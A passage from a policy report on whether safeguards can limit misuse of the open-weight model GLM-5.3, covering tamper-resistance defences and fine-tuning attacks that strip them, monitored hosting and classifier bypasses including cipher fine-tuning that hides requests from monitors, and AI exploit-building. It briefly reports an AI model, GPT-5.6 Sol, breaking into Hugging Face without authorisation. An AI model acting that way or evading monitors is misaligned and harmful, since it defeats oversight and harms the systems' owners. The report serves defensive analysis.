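The defences did better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful, then tuned the defences to resist it. Booster lowered the harmfulness score of one tampered model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of another only from 0.56 to 0.41. Every defended model scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength version of the same attack. Such defences may therefore be useful against careless fine-tuning and low-effort attacks, even though they fail against determined ones.

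Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. In preliminary tests, two larger models were about as easy to tamper with. Under the same attack, Llama 3 reached 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with 8 billion. These results are weak evidence about a model the size of GLM-5.3, but they give no reason to expect large models to resist tampering better.

TAR's loss of ability shows up again in a smaller comparison. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, reduce the whole cost curve to one score:

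score = average over the attack of (safety × ability)

where safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong and ability is its average on three general tests. Over 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning, TAR had the lowest score of the eleven models, 0.145. It averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for ability. The highest score, 0.358, went to an undefended model from Microsoft.

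This score is a questionable measure of a defence. It falls when a model loses ability during the attack, even though a self-destruction defence is designed to cause that loss. It also gives a high safety rating to a model that had little knowledge of biology to begin with. Two separate curves are more useful because they show whether the model was already poor when the developer released it or became poor during the attack.

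### Seventy-two longer attacks

Unlike Hossain and colleagues, who varied the attack in many ways, Zloczower and colleagues held the attack fixed and let it run. They built six defended versions of each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and fine-tuned every version at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In each run, they trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times over and measured its harmfulness and ability at 21 points. They attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison.

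All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference in that setting.

Attacks also did not always make the model less capable. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama 2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its ability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

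The defence held in one case, where VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every point and every learning rate. But the VAA version had an ability score of only 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so few people would choose it. The defence might also have failed under a longer attack.

In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful but less capable model. Zephyr defended with CTRAP rose from 0.028 to 0.521 in harmfulness and fell from 0.574 to 0.501 in ability, a loss an attacker might well accept. Qwen3 defended with VAA lost more ability, falling from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would score on most of the questions. Its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241. This was a success for the defence, although VAA was not designed to make models self-destruct.

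Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defences delay harmful fine-tuning, but their curves suggest the delay was often short. In most runs, the defended model became harmful during the first pass through the examples, over about the same stretch of training as the undefended one. The experiment can't measure the delay precisely, because the early measurements were taken while training was still speeding up.

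The longest attack would take one modern GPU about half an hour and cost around a dollar, by the rule of thumb used earlier for the filtered models, though less efficient code might raise that to a few dollars. A defence that fails against such an attack would do little to deter a criminal group. The researchers tested six of the fifteen defences, with one set of harmful examples and one run per combination, so a different defence or attack could give another result.

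### Slowing down the training itself

Rosati and colleagues took a more mathematical approach. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a loss surface, one step at a time. If the surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots the bottom and makes things worse, so the largest safe step is about

1 / *L*

where *L* now stands for the sharpest curvature. Smaller steps mean more of them. For a general smooth surface, the number of steps needed can grow with *L*², and even the best methods of this kind on the easiest surfaces need a number that grows with √*L*. A defender who makes *L* enormous without changing the model's answers would therefore make fine-tuning very slow.

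A model with two weights shows that this is possible. Suppose it multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If both are 1, the output equals the input. If *a* is 1,000 and *b* is 0.001, the output is the same, but any change to *b* now has 1,000 times as much effect. The curvature in *b* is proportional to *a*², so it is a million times as large, and the largest safe step for *b* is a million times smaller.

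The method, SpecDef, does something similar to a real model. It greatly enlarges a few of the strongest effects in some layers and adds layers that cancel the change. This took seconds on a model with 20 billion weights and left scores on general tests within about one point of the original. If the effects were enlarged enough, the model broke down when the researchers tried to fine-tune it at any of the usual learning rates, even with training methods designed to cope with sharp curvature.

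SpecDef has several limits, which Rosati and colleagues state plainly. It blocks all fine-tuning, not just harmful fine-tuning, so a hospital could not adapt a protected model to its own documents. And an attacker who understands the method can undo it. They prove that if the largest enlargement in the model is *M*, the attacker can reduce it to

*M*^(1/*k*)

by making the model about *k* times larger. An enlargement of 1,000,000 falls to 1,000 with a model twice the size and to 100 with one three times the size. In a test on a small model, undoing an enlargement of 100,000 in every layer took about four times as many weights, and undoing one of 10,000,000 took about ten times as many. The attacker's training became slower and used more memory, but it worked.

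The proof covers any defence that works only by slowing training, under fairly standard assumptions about how the model is built. It doesn't rule out defences that keep the knowledge out of the model from the start, such as filtering the training data. Rosati and colleagues expect slowing training to deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a government developing weapons. Slowing training also doesn't stop people who jailbreak the model instead of training it.

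### The defender moves first

Zloczower and colleagues offer a general reason for all these failures. The defender commits to one set of weights, which the attacker can study before deciding how to train them and for how long. The attacker can always train for longer than the developer prepared for, for example by using 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on a model prepared for 1,000. The attacker also benefits from waiting, because attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper while the released weights stay the same. If the price of computing power fell by a factor of four every year (an assumption for illustration), an attack that cost $10,000 at release would cost about $160 three years later.

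The argument is sound but incomplete, because a defender who moves first can still win. Someone who encrypts a file also commits in advance, and the attacker can study the result indefinitely. Encryption can still work because each extra digit in the key adds almost no work for the user but multiplies the work of guessing it. Whether a defense holds depends on how fast the attacker's work grows compared with the defender's.

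So far that comparison looks bad for defenders. TAR's 48,000 steps of simulated attack (750 cycles of 64 steps) gave reliable protection against some attacks for about 500 steps. SpecDef takes the defender very little work, but the attacker's work also grows slowly. To double the size of the model that the attacker needs, the defender has to square the enlargement, which is limited by the range of numbers computers can represent. A defence would defeat the first-mover argument if the work of removing it grew as steeply as the work of guessing a key. Nobody has found such a defence for model weights, and the proof about slowing training rules out one approach to finding it.

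### Whether a higher cost is worth having

A defence that someone can eventually break may still be worth building. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR, and present it as a supplement to other protections. Qi and colleagues compare such defences to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. That rating is useful even though the safe can be opened given more time, and a developer could make a similarly modest claim about a model.

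A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police in that time. Someone fine-tuning a downloaded model at home sets off no alarm and can take as long as they like. Delaying them protects people only if something else happens in the meantime, such as defenders fixing the software flaws that the model can find.

One team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else, so a defence has to deter the richest and most skilled person willing to share, not the average attacker. Anthropic estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's refusals costs $1,200. A defence that raised the cost tenfold, to $12,000, would put off many hobbyists, but a criminal group could easily afford it. A hundredfold increase, to $120,000, might start to deter some groups.

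The case for tamper resistance is much stronger when nobody is attacking the model. A school that accidentally weakens a model's refusals has no reason to train for longer or try other settings until the safeguard breaks. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a defence called CRL didn't help against malicious tampering, but it reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Booster's success against the weakened attack also supports this use. A developer could reasonably adopt such a defence if it doesn't make the model noticeably worse, but should describe it as protection against accidents.

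### Only the repaired version is protected

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has only the defended weights. That can be true of a new model whose developer adds the defence before release, but not of GLM-5.3. If Z.ai added a defence now, the cost of getting an unrestricted model would be

the smaller of (cost of breaking the repaired version, cost of finding and stripping an original)

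As long as copies of the original model are easy to find, an attacker can use one instead of breaking the repaired version. That costs about $1,200 for most kinds of harm and close to nothing for attacks on software, however expensive the repaired version is to break. Tamper-resistant safeguards would do more for a model that had leaked to only a few people. For GLM-5.3, they could mainly help people who fine-tune the repaired version for honest purposes, and a loss of ability like TAR's 11 points would send many of those people back to the original.

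## Serving the model only through monitored hosts

Safeguards in a model's weights have to work against people who can alter those weights. Monitored hosting avoids this problem by keeping the weights with a provider that screens requests and can suspend users. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can easily disable it. Customers of a hosted service can't disable the filter because it runs on the provider's computers.

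### One request, step by step

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, is a well-documented example. Since it is the same model as Mythos 5, its suitability for the public depends largely on the safeguards Anthropic has added, for instance when a customer asks it to build a chain of exploits against a company's server.

The request comes from an account, which normally gives the provider an email address and payment details. The provider can use these to recognise a returning customer, but often can't tell from them who the customer is. For Mythos 5, Anthropic checks the organisation before granting access.

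Next, smaller AI models called classifiers screen the request for signs of misuse. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the subjects they screen for include offensive hacking, biology and chemistry that could be used for harm, and large-scale distillation of Claude into other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an exploit chain as an example of a clearly dangerous request. The classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as finding flaws in a program, and some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so with a wide margin they tend to unlock something harmless.

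A wide margin produces many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 harmful ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 200 flagged requests is harmful, so a provider that banned everyone it flagged would mostly ban honest customers.

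Anthropic instead sends flagged requests to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch. By default, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Constellation Research, the customer sees a notice and the conversation stays with Opus until they switch back. Opus has its own safeguards and may refuse to build the exploit chain, but most people with an innocent biology question should still get a useful answer. This works only if the weaker model is weak enough, so a provider has to reconsider the arrangement whenever it upgrades that model.

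If the classifiers let the request through, Fable 5 may still refuse because of its training. If it starts to answer, the classifiers also check its output, which can reveal a harmful purpose that the prompt disguised. To make coordinated attacks on the safeguards harder, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those its biology classifier stops. It charges for blocked requests only in the categories with the fewest false alarms.

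Finally, the provider keeps a record of requests. Someone can split an attack into requests that each look harmless, but a provider that reviews the whole series may notice the pattern and close the account. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help it manage malicious activity, and does not train new models on it.

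These checks interrupt few sessions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the weaker model takes over in under 5% of them. SecurityBrief Asia reports that outside testers, whom Anthropic offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. That is a good result, though criminals will spend far longer if the model is worth it.

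### Fixing a hosted model after launch

Amazon researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, which barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

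Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day with the classifier in place for everyone. The classifier also caused more false alarms during routine programming.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the danger was small. Every other model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others can check. If the finding is right, the order took away a hosted model because of an attack that people could already produce with a downloaded one.

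Anthropic has also loosened a safeguard on Fable 5 after launch. It released the model with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, added detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. A company that releases weights can't start with strict limits and loosen them later, because downloaders won't wait for the company to permit more uses.

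A host also has to decide which bypasses to fix first. Anthropic proposes scoring each one on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

A developer that has never released its model's weights can use all of these measures. A company that launched a capable model with no safeguards could add identity checks, classifiers and logging the following week, and attackers would have no older copy to use instead. Thinking Machines Lab recommends that developers use the period before publishing weights deliberately, with possible stages including monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, but *GLM-5.3 Makes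 Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

### What hosts of open-weight models do

Once weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can serve the model. Z.ai can screen its own customers, but every other host decides for itself whether to do the same, and no host can screen people who run the model themselves.

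The large cloud platforms added some protection when they began offering DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Microsoft turned its content filter on by default and let customers opt out. Amazon strongly recommended its own filter, Guardrails, but left customers to add it. These filters were useful because the model's own refusals were so weak, especially for companies building public chatbots. But Microsoft's filter mainly covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A request to find a flaw in a web server fits none of these categories, so a filter of this kind would do little about GLM-5.3's most worrying ability.

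Independent hosts mostly compete on price and speed. GMI Cloud, which rents out hardware, compares several hosts of GLM-5, an earlier model in the series. It lists DeepInfra as the cheapest and Fireworks and Wafer as the fastest. Hosts generally forbid illegal use in their terms, but it is much less clear how many check for it. Another host, Together AI, has offered customers Meta's free classifier, Llama Guard, as an option. An optional filter helps a business that wants to protect its own users, but an attacker with an account will leave it off.

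A government tester such as CAISI could fairly easily find out what hosts actually screen for. It could send the same few hundred requests to every host of GLM-5.3 and to a copy of the model that it runs itself, then compare the answers. If a host consistently refused requests that the tester's copy answered, the host's screening would probably be the reason. The tester could also check whether hosts ever suspend accounts for repeated malicious requests, which may matter more than filtering.

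Z.ai's licence gives it some influence over the largest hosts. The Italian IT firm noze explains in *GLM-5.3* that a business selling access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers, so it could presumably require screening. But the companies subject to review, such as Microsoft and Amazon, probably already have better safeguards than most. Smaller hosts are exempt, as are services that only pass requests on to someone else's host. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released at about the same time, has a standard permissive licence with no such condition.

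A condition on all hosts, whatever their revenue, would be more useful. Z.ai could require anyone who sells access to its next model to screen and log its use. It would have trouble enforcing this against an obscure host abroad, but popular hosts are identifiable businesses that could lose contracts.

### Is GLM-5.3 too big to run without a host?

If only a data centre can run a model, perhaps nearly everyone will have to go through a host. GLM-5.3 is a good test because its standard version is about 743 gigabytes. Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, says it fits on a server with eight Nvidia H200s. Hardly anyone owns such a server, but on 27 November 2026 Spheron rented one out for $38.96 an hour. GMI Cloud advertises the same chips at $2.60 an hour each, or $20.80 for eight.

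ExploitGym, the attack-building test in Z.ai's model card, gives an idea of an attacker's costs. In the longer version of the test, GLM-5.3 had six hours per task at an assumed 115 tokens a second, or about 2.5 million tokens. Spheron expects a rented server to produce around 175 tokens a second, so generating that many would take about four hours and cost roughly $150 per task. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 15% of the tasks, so each success would cost about $1,000. Running several attempts at once on the same server would lower the cost.

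The same 2.5 million tokens would cost about $11 from Z.ai's API, excluding input charges. Hosts can charge so little partly because they process many customers' requests together. Spheron calculates that renting a server becomes cheaper than using the API at about 3.4 billion output tokens a month, but at the speed it assumes, one server would produce only about 450 million. A host is therefore much cheaper for most honest users, but an attacker might willingly pay an extra $140 to avoid scrutiny.

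Compressed versions lower the cost further. One that stores each weight in four bits needs about 372 gigabytes and runs on four H200s, at half the price. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, ran a more heavily compressed version of GLM-5.2 on a desktop computer, a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory, at about 21.6 tokens a second. GLM-5.3 is about the same size, so it should run about as fast. At that speed, one ExploitGym attempt would take around 32 hours, which is slow but bearable for someone who wants to avoid rental companies. Unsloth says a heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3-Flash runs on machines with 128 gigabytes.

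Compression makes a model worse. Unsloth puts the accuracy of GLM-5.2 at around 82% when the model is compressed by 84%. The loss may matter more in a long attack than in a short answer. If, to use invented figures again, a model gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, it completes all 50 about 61% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes them only 22% of the time. Models notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the real loss would be smaller. Running Irregular's intrusion scenarios on compressed copies of GLM-5.3 would show how much of its attacking ability survives.

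On 2 September, within days of the release, noze counted 74,544 downloads of Unsloth's compressed GLM-5.3 and 94,403 of the original. Hardware requirements at release are therefore a poor guide to who will be able to run the model a few weeks later.

### How much use goes through hosts

The volume of hosted use is large. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that Fireworks claims to serve more than 40 trillion tokens a day. It also predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because a host runs the hardware for them. The price comparison above supports that prediction.

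The share of all use that this represents is much harder to estimate. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, has published data on what people use models for, but *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that the data leave out models running on people's own machines. Download counts don't measure that use either, since one download can serve a whole company or never be run.

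Judging by the prices, hosts probably handle most use of the largest models and a much smaller share of the use of small ones. If the main hosts of GLM-5.3 screened well, most use of it could become reasonably safe. But people planning an attack have the most reason to pay for a private server, so they could be far less likely than other users to go through a host.

### Checks by companies that rent out hardware

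A company that rents out GPUs can check who its customers are, but it normally doesn't see what they do with the machines. Spheron advertises servers that are ready in under two minutes, with no contract and a minimum rental of 20 minutes. That leaves little time for vetting, unless it happens when the customer opens the account.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting rule would not have covered most of what an attacker does with GLM-5.3, because running the model takes one server and no training. Even stripping its refusals takes an experienced team only 600 GPU hours by Anthropic's estimate, or about three days on the same server. Many ordinary businesses rent that much, so cloud companies could not identify an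 attacker by the size of an order.

Identity checks would be more useful after an attack. If investigators traced the attack to a rented server, the rental company could tell them who had paid for it. The company could also shut off a server when victims complained. An attacker can make this harder by running the model on one machine and launching the attack from another. Reading customers' prompts would catch more misuse, but many honest customers rent a private server so that nobody else reads their data.

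### Fine-tuning on the host's computers

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies training examples, and the provider trains the model and serves the result without handing over the weights. Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, so a host like Fireworks that safeguarded only the standard version of a model would miss most of what it serves.

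Customers can remove safeguards through a provider's fine-tuning service, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's service. But the provider still has the weights, so it can test the new model's refusals, repeat the refusal training, or decline to serve the model. Its classifiers also keep working when the model no longer refuses. However, Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can use a fine-tuning service to teach a model to communicate in a cipher, which hides harmful requests and answers from the classifiers.

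The provider can also restore knowledge that unlearning removed. McKinney and colleagues took versions of Zephyr-7B that had undergone K-FADE, RMU or ELM and fine-tuned each for 200 steps on Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers, or a little of the text that the model was supposed to forget. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost score on WMDP's biology questions. For RMU and ELM, even the Wikipedia articles were enough. K-FADE was the most resistant to fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, but the biology papers reversed its effect.

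The researchers then added the original unlearning change to the fine-tuned weights:

served weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Suppose that one weight was 0.50 in the original model and 0.42 after unlearning, a change of −0.08. If a customer's training moves it to 0.47, the host adds the same −0.08 and serves the model with 0.39. This takes one addition per weight, so a host could do it after every customer's training run.

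This lowered the biology scores again, but restored only some of the original effect. The experiment didn't measure whether the customer's own training still worked afterwards, which would matter to a hospital that had paid for better summaries of its records. A larger test should measure this as well as the biology scores.

A host serving GLM-5.3 could use this method to stop an honest customer's training from accidentally restoring knowledge of dangerous viruses. Someone who wanted that knowledge would fine-tune a downloaded copy instead. The method would be more effective for a model whose weights were never released, because the customer would have no other copy to train.

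### Ways around a monitored host

If one host turns an attacker away, the attacker can try another. This is a serious problem for an open-weight model, because strict screening costs a host money and annoys customers, and a rival can offer the same model without it. Hosts could agree on a minimum standard for screening and warn each other about banned customers. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, and the same reasoning supports regulating all hosts equally, because careful hosts would lose less business to careless ones.

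Such rules apply only within a country's borders, and customers can reach a foreign host over the internet. The US government could make Fable 5 unavailable worldwide because one American company controlled it, but no single government can do that to GLM-5.3. Payment companies may have more influence, as they did when they pressed Civitai to change its rules, but they can't do much about a host that takes cryptocurrency or charges nothing.

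Attackers can also use somebody else's account. In early 2025 Microsoft described a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, altered the services to get past their safeguards, and resold access to people making sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft revoked the group's access, went to court and seized a website the group relied on. Identity checks had failed because the accounts belonged to real customers, but Microsoft could still cut the group off once it noticed, which nobody could have done if the group had been running a downloaded model.

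### What monitoring costs honest users

Many organisations have good reasons to avoid a monitored host. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) notes that downloadable models may appeal to security teams that can't easily send source code and logs off-site, though these teams then have to do their own logging and monitoring. Anthropic retains all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and Forrester warns that safety monitoring now makes government access more likely. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic introduced protections for business customers in September that it presents as equivalent to keeping no data while still letting it police misuse. Customers would need independent audits to verify this.

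False alarms are a more everyday problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The provider can adjust the safeguards, as Anthropic did for biology, but customers have to wait for it to do so.

Dependence on a few companies is harder to fix. On 12 June, people worldwide lost a tool they were working with because of a dispute they had no part in, and they did not get it back for nearly three weeks. With an open-weight model served by several competing hosts, they could have switched to another host. Vetted access partly solves this problem for defenders, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations before it reopened Fable 5 to the public. But a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used piece of software may be less able to pass such vetting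 than a large company with a security department, and may therefore prefer a downloaded model that nobody can switch off.

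## Whether better defences can make a released model less dangerous

No remedy so far affects someone who runs an original copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server. But what that person can do with it depends partly on how secure the target is, and defenders can improve that. An attack that gets into a hospital's network in September may fail in December because the hospital has installed its updates, even though the attacker's model weights are the same.

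A repair leaves a share *q* + (1 − *q*)*r* of misuse, where *q* is the share of attempts that use original copies and *r* is how often the repair fails. Now suppose that only a fraction *s* of the attempts that get past the repair also get past the target's defences. The share that remains is

*s* × (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

With the invented numbers used earlier (*q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.2), 44 of 100 attempts got past the repair, including all 30 that used original copies. If better defences stop half of each kind of attempt, 22 succeed, 15 of them with original copies. Better defences are the only remedy that works against copies nobody can recall.

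Defenders can lower *s* by fixing the flaws the model would exploit, by using the same model themselves, or by improving their defences until a model with fixed weights can no longer get past them.

### A head start of a few months

If the best closed models are ahead of the open ones, defenders can use the closed models to find flaws before attackers can download anything comparable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lead shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far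 in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall because it plans badly, not because it lacks hacking skill. The networks also had no staff or software defending them. The estimate compares models with each other, and is little guide to how either would do against a well-run company.

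AISI declined to predict whether open models would match the big jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 very nearly did in one respect, building working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. Later estimates put GLM-5.3's own lag at four months (CAISI) and six to seven months (Epoch AI), in the same range as AISI's estimate.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it deliberately gave defenders a head start by limiting access to a trusted group of them, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The defenders had a little under five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August.

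Whether five months is enough depends on how long it takes to find a flaw, write a fix and install it. Suppose the first two steps take six weeks. A browser that updates itself within days then has the fix months before the attackers' model arrives, but a hospital scanner whose manufacturer approves updates twice a year may still be vulnerable when it does.

### Fixing flaws faster than attackers use them

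In *a year to fix security*, a software developer who blogs as jyn argues that frontier models have made finding and fixing flaws fast, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes". GitLab, a program that many organisations use to store and manage their code, shows how hard that can be. In September 2026, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in it one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The flaw let them read files on the server without logging in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then gave government agencies three days to patch a GitLab flaw of maximum severity, apparently the same one (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). Attackers therefore had several days to exploit the flaw before the agencies' deadline.

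A flaw can remain even after people promptly install an update. The volunteers behind Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system, rebuilt their GitLab server in October after someone tried to break in. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that they had upgraded GitLab, but the upgrade didn't fix the flaw, which was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in either GitLab case, and attackers exploited some flaws this quickly before they had capable open models.

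A fix can also help attackers, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model had up to 48 hours, and only information that was available when each version came out. It built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

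Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours, not counting preparation. All the Firefox work together cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, and a real attacker would have to pay for some of that too. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no working attack. Still, Firefox and Chrome ship updates once a week, so a fix published just after one release can wait nearly seven days for the next, which is ample time for a model that needs two days. Attacking a flaw that is already public can cost even less. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the hosting company Donweb's blog, reports that Anthropic got the model to build one such attack for $20.40.

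This means a released model doesn't necessarily get safer with age. Each fix protects people who install it at once from a flaw that GLM-5.3 could have exploited, but it also provides a hint that makes the model more useful for attacking people who don't. An old copy of GLM-5.3 could become less dangerous to Firefox users and more dangerous to a dentist's unmaintained server in the same month.

Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them sooner. Secrecy is awkward for open-source projects, which do their work in public. It may not help closed-source developers for long either, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can recover the same hints from finished Windows programs without their source code.

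Official advice is getting more demanding. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two AI models had just beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. Both are closed, but if open models remain seven months or less behind closed ones, people will be able to download something similar by mid-2027. Few organisations can patch within hours today. Disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online is often easier, and also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

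### Using the same model for defence

GLM-5.3's ability to find software flaws makes it dangerous, but it is also useful to the people who maintain software. Z.ai says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Finding flaws doesn't fix them, but a small project that Glasswing never invited can now run its own search. The Epoch experiment also helped defenders, because GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in the 27 October release after the researchers reported it.

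The best-known case of an open model helping in a real emergency is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where investigators used GLM-5.2 after commercial services blocked their analysis. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that the intruder was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, acting without authorisation. The article credits GLM-5.2 with containing the attack, but the investigators describe it only as a tool for working out what had happened.

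The case shows that a defender can benefit from a model weaker than the attacker's. Reading the records of an attack is presumably easier than carrying it out. The case is a good argument for letting defenders use models without strict filters, but a weaker one for the claim that releasing weights makes the world safer overall. A closed provider could have given a vetted company the same help, though a company under attack at night may not have time to apply for access.

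Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests AI models for hacking ability, discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, partly by letting them eliminate bugs in bulk. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more, at least in the short term, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker whose AI agent makes a mistake can try again, but a hospital needs someone to check its agent's work, because patients may suffer if the agent wrongly shuts down a server.

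Both could be right about different targets. Google can fix a flaw once and protect everyone who uses Chrome, so it benefits greatly from a model that finds many bugs. A town council with one overworked technician gains little from a list of 50 flaws in its systems, while an attacker needs only one of them.

### Falling behind newer defences

GLM-5.3 might become obsolete as defences improve, because its weights won't change. The NCSC says attacks run by AI agents are "noisy", meaning that the agents try so many things that monitoring software can easily notice them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A company that monitors its network could therefore stop many attacks that succeed in AISI's simulations, where nobody is watching.

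But attackers can improve a model after its release. They can put the same weights into better software at any time, and the NCSC warns that future attack software may be harder to detect. They can also train the model further, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and Saxe expects governments to do this with Chinese open models. Although an unmodified copy may well look harmless in two years, one that a skilled team has kept up to date may not.

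Attackers will also move to newer models. When Epoch published its Firefox results on 30 October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early tests suggested might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If GLM-5.3 becomes less dangerous only because attackers prefer something better, its marginal risk falls, but nobody is safer. Defenders have to be ready for the latest open model each time one is released.

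### What happened in GLM-5.3's first months

On 29 September, a month after the weights were released, Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious actors can do. Fasano and colleagues added that defenders could benefit too. Their evidence came from tests rather than real attacks.

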